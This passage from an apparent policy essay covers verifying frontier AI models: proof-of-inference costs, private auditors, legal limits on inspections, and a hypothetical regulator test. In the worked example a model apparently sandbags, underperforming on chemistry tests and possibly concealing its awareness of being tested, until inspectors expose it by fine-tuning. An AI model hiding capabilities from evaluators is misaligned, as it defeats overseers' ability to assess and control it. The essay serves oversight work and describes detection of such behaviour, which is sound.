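|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
| Main operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| A whole generated answer | 0.12 to 0.27 billion | About 1 minute for every 86 to 174 tokens |

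The largest models are far bigger than any in the table. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the 131-second proof would take almost three hours for a model with a trillion parameters, and a test of 400 questions would take about seven weeks on one chip. More chips would shorten this, but memory is also a limit. Xia and colleagues found that proving one step of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion parameters could require more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has.

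Progress has been fast, though. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, with a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would make proofs practical for much larger models. But noze points out that in August the company had not disclosed which proof system it used, so outsiders could not check whether a false claim would be caught.

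Proofs with weaker guarantees can take much less time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to prove the same kind of computation. However, the new proof reveals some of the model's weights to whoever checks it, which may be acceptable if the weights are public but not if they are secret.

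Even a fast proof would leave several gaps. Liang and colleagues' method reveals the questions to the developer and requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret. It tests a simplified copy with rounded weights, which might behave slightly differently. The proof also covers only the committed weights, so the developer could still serve customers a different model. For now, the commitment is the most useful part, because it takes little computation and works well with an on-site inspection.

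### Auditors instead of officials

A government can also have private bodies inspect models, so that officials see the conclusions but never the model itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several such bodies and let developers choose whether to join one. A developer that met its body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball expects competing bodies to adapt faster than a single regulator. The government would also hold no copy of the weights for an intelligence agency to exploit or a thief to steal.

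California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but as passed it did not require an outside audit. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. California's choices matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have developed similar frameworks.

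Critics usually object to private auditors because developers choose and pay them. An auditor that gives bad marks may lose the next contract, and if several licensed bodies compete, developers may favour the most lenient. Ball includes safeguards against auditors competing on leniency. Mitch and colleagues expect industry-run certification to have weaker security requirements than a government system, since strict requirements would discourage companies from joining.

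An evaluator can depend on AI developers without being paid by them. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models. Critics in the discussion of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* suggest that evaluators worry about losing access if they speak out.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make audits much more accurate. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) had auditors randomly assigned to some factories. These auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and others rechecked some of their measurements. They were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. A hidden ability in an AI model is harder to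 recheck than smoke from a chimney, but an AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes another source of auditors for the American framework. It objects that the NSA's director helps both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would make the assessments, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and trained staff, and developers do not pay them. But the Defense Department funds several of them, so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a developer than from the department.

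### Legal limits on each demand

Technical designs limit what an inspector can take, but they can't tell whether the inspection is justified. Laws can do more about that, although each limit leaves some failures untouched:

| Limit | What it could prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A court or board approves each demand | Demands without a good reason | Misleading requests that the court cannot check |
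| Two people must act together | Abuse by one employee, or theft with one stolen password | Abuse that both people, or their superiors, want |
| Tamper-evident records of every access | Hiding an access afterwards | Access by a route that leaves no record |
| Notice to the developer | Secret copying and forged orders | Harm to users, if the developer may not tell them |
| Published yearly counts | Unnoticed growth from a few demands to thousands | Abuse of a single demand |
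| An expiry date | Forgotten accounts and use for new purposes | Use of anything the inspectors have already copied |

Court approval is a weak safeguard if the judges hear only one side. American judges reported rejecting no wiretap applications in 2015. British law requires a judicial commissioner to approve orders like the one Apple received, but that requirement evidently did not stop a secret order that covered users worldwide. A board reviewing requests for access to AI systems would need members who understand the tests, and someone whose job is to argue against each request. It could then ask whether a test through an API would be enough.

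Two-person control works best when the two people have different employers, as with American wiretaps and Ozzie's proposal for locked phones. For AI, both the regulator and the developer could be required to approve a session before an inspector's account opens. The law would then have to require the developer to approve sessions that the board has authorised, or the developer could block any inspection.

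A tamper-evident record uses hashes, the same kind of fingerprint as a commitment. Each new entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. If the regulator, the developer and the court each keep the latest hash, none of them can rewrite the record without the others noticing. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses a related structure to record a model's computations. Web browsers have relied on public logs of this kind for years to expose fraudulent website certificates, so the technology is mature. But somebody has to read the record to catch abuse. One NSA employee monitored women's phone numbers for about five years before the agency found out.

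A developer given notice of what inspectors suspect may retrain the model before they arrive. The regulator can reduce this risk by demanding a commitment to the current weights before explaining the purpose of the inspection.

None of these limits applies when officials make an informal request. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, apparently without a formal order, so a court would have had nothing to approve and a yearly count might have missed the request. A law could require officials to record and count informal requests as well, and forbid them to penalise a developer for refusing one.

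### A test from start to finish

Suppose a former employee tells a regulator that a company's new model can help design nerve agents, although it did badly on the company's own chemistry tests. The regulator asks an independent board for permission to test one named version for four weeks, which would include retraining it. The board agrees but forbids the regulator from taking a copy of the model.

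The company gives the regulator a hash of the weights before learning what the regulator suspects. Inspectors still have to check that the company's customers use these weights, so they send a thousand ordinary questions to both the test version and the public service and look for systematic differences in the answers. The comparison can't rule out every substitution, but it would probably expose a much weaker model.

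The company sets up an enclave on its own premises, and the inspectors seal the computers. Both sides approve the code. The company can read the program that will retrain the model, but not the examples or questions. The inspectors use problems about related but less harmful chemicals to limit the danger if the questions leak.

The model solves 22 per cent of 400 problems. It may be hiding its ability because it has recognised the test, so the inspectors read its written reasoning for signs of this. Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models are likely to conceal such awareness better, so finding no signs would not rule it out. The inspectors therefore retrain the model on 300 solved examples and test it again on problems it has not seen. Its score rises to 71 per cent.

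Retraining might have given the model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had. To check, the inspectors retrain an older model from the same company on the same examples. Its score rises 11 percentage points, from 20 to 31 per cent, compared with 49 points for the newer model. With 400 problems, chance could move each score by about 5 points, too little to explain the difference. The newer model might also learn faster, so the inspectors retrain both models on an unrelated subject. If both gain about 10 points there, the newer model most likely had a hidden ability in chemistry.

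Only a short table of scores leaves the enclave. The retrained model is more dangerous than the original, but it disappears when the enclave stops and the chip destroys the key. The company can dispute the method and ask for trade secrets to be removed, but it can't remove the scores. The inspectors' accounts close after four weeks, and the regulator adds the demand to its yearly count. The regulator can then require stronger safeguards without having held the weights.

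Nobody has yet shown that all of this works for a model as large as the best ones of late 2026. If the enclave could not hold the model, the inspectors could run the same test on the company's ordinary servers, set to log who connected but not what they asked, though they would then have to trust the company more.

If the retrained model had scored only 24 per cent, the result would also be harder to interpret, because the ability might not exist or the inspectors might have chosen the wrong examples. The regulator would probably want to try again, and the board would have to decide how many unsuccessful tests a company must accept before the suspicion lapses.
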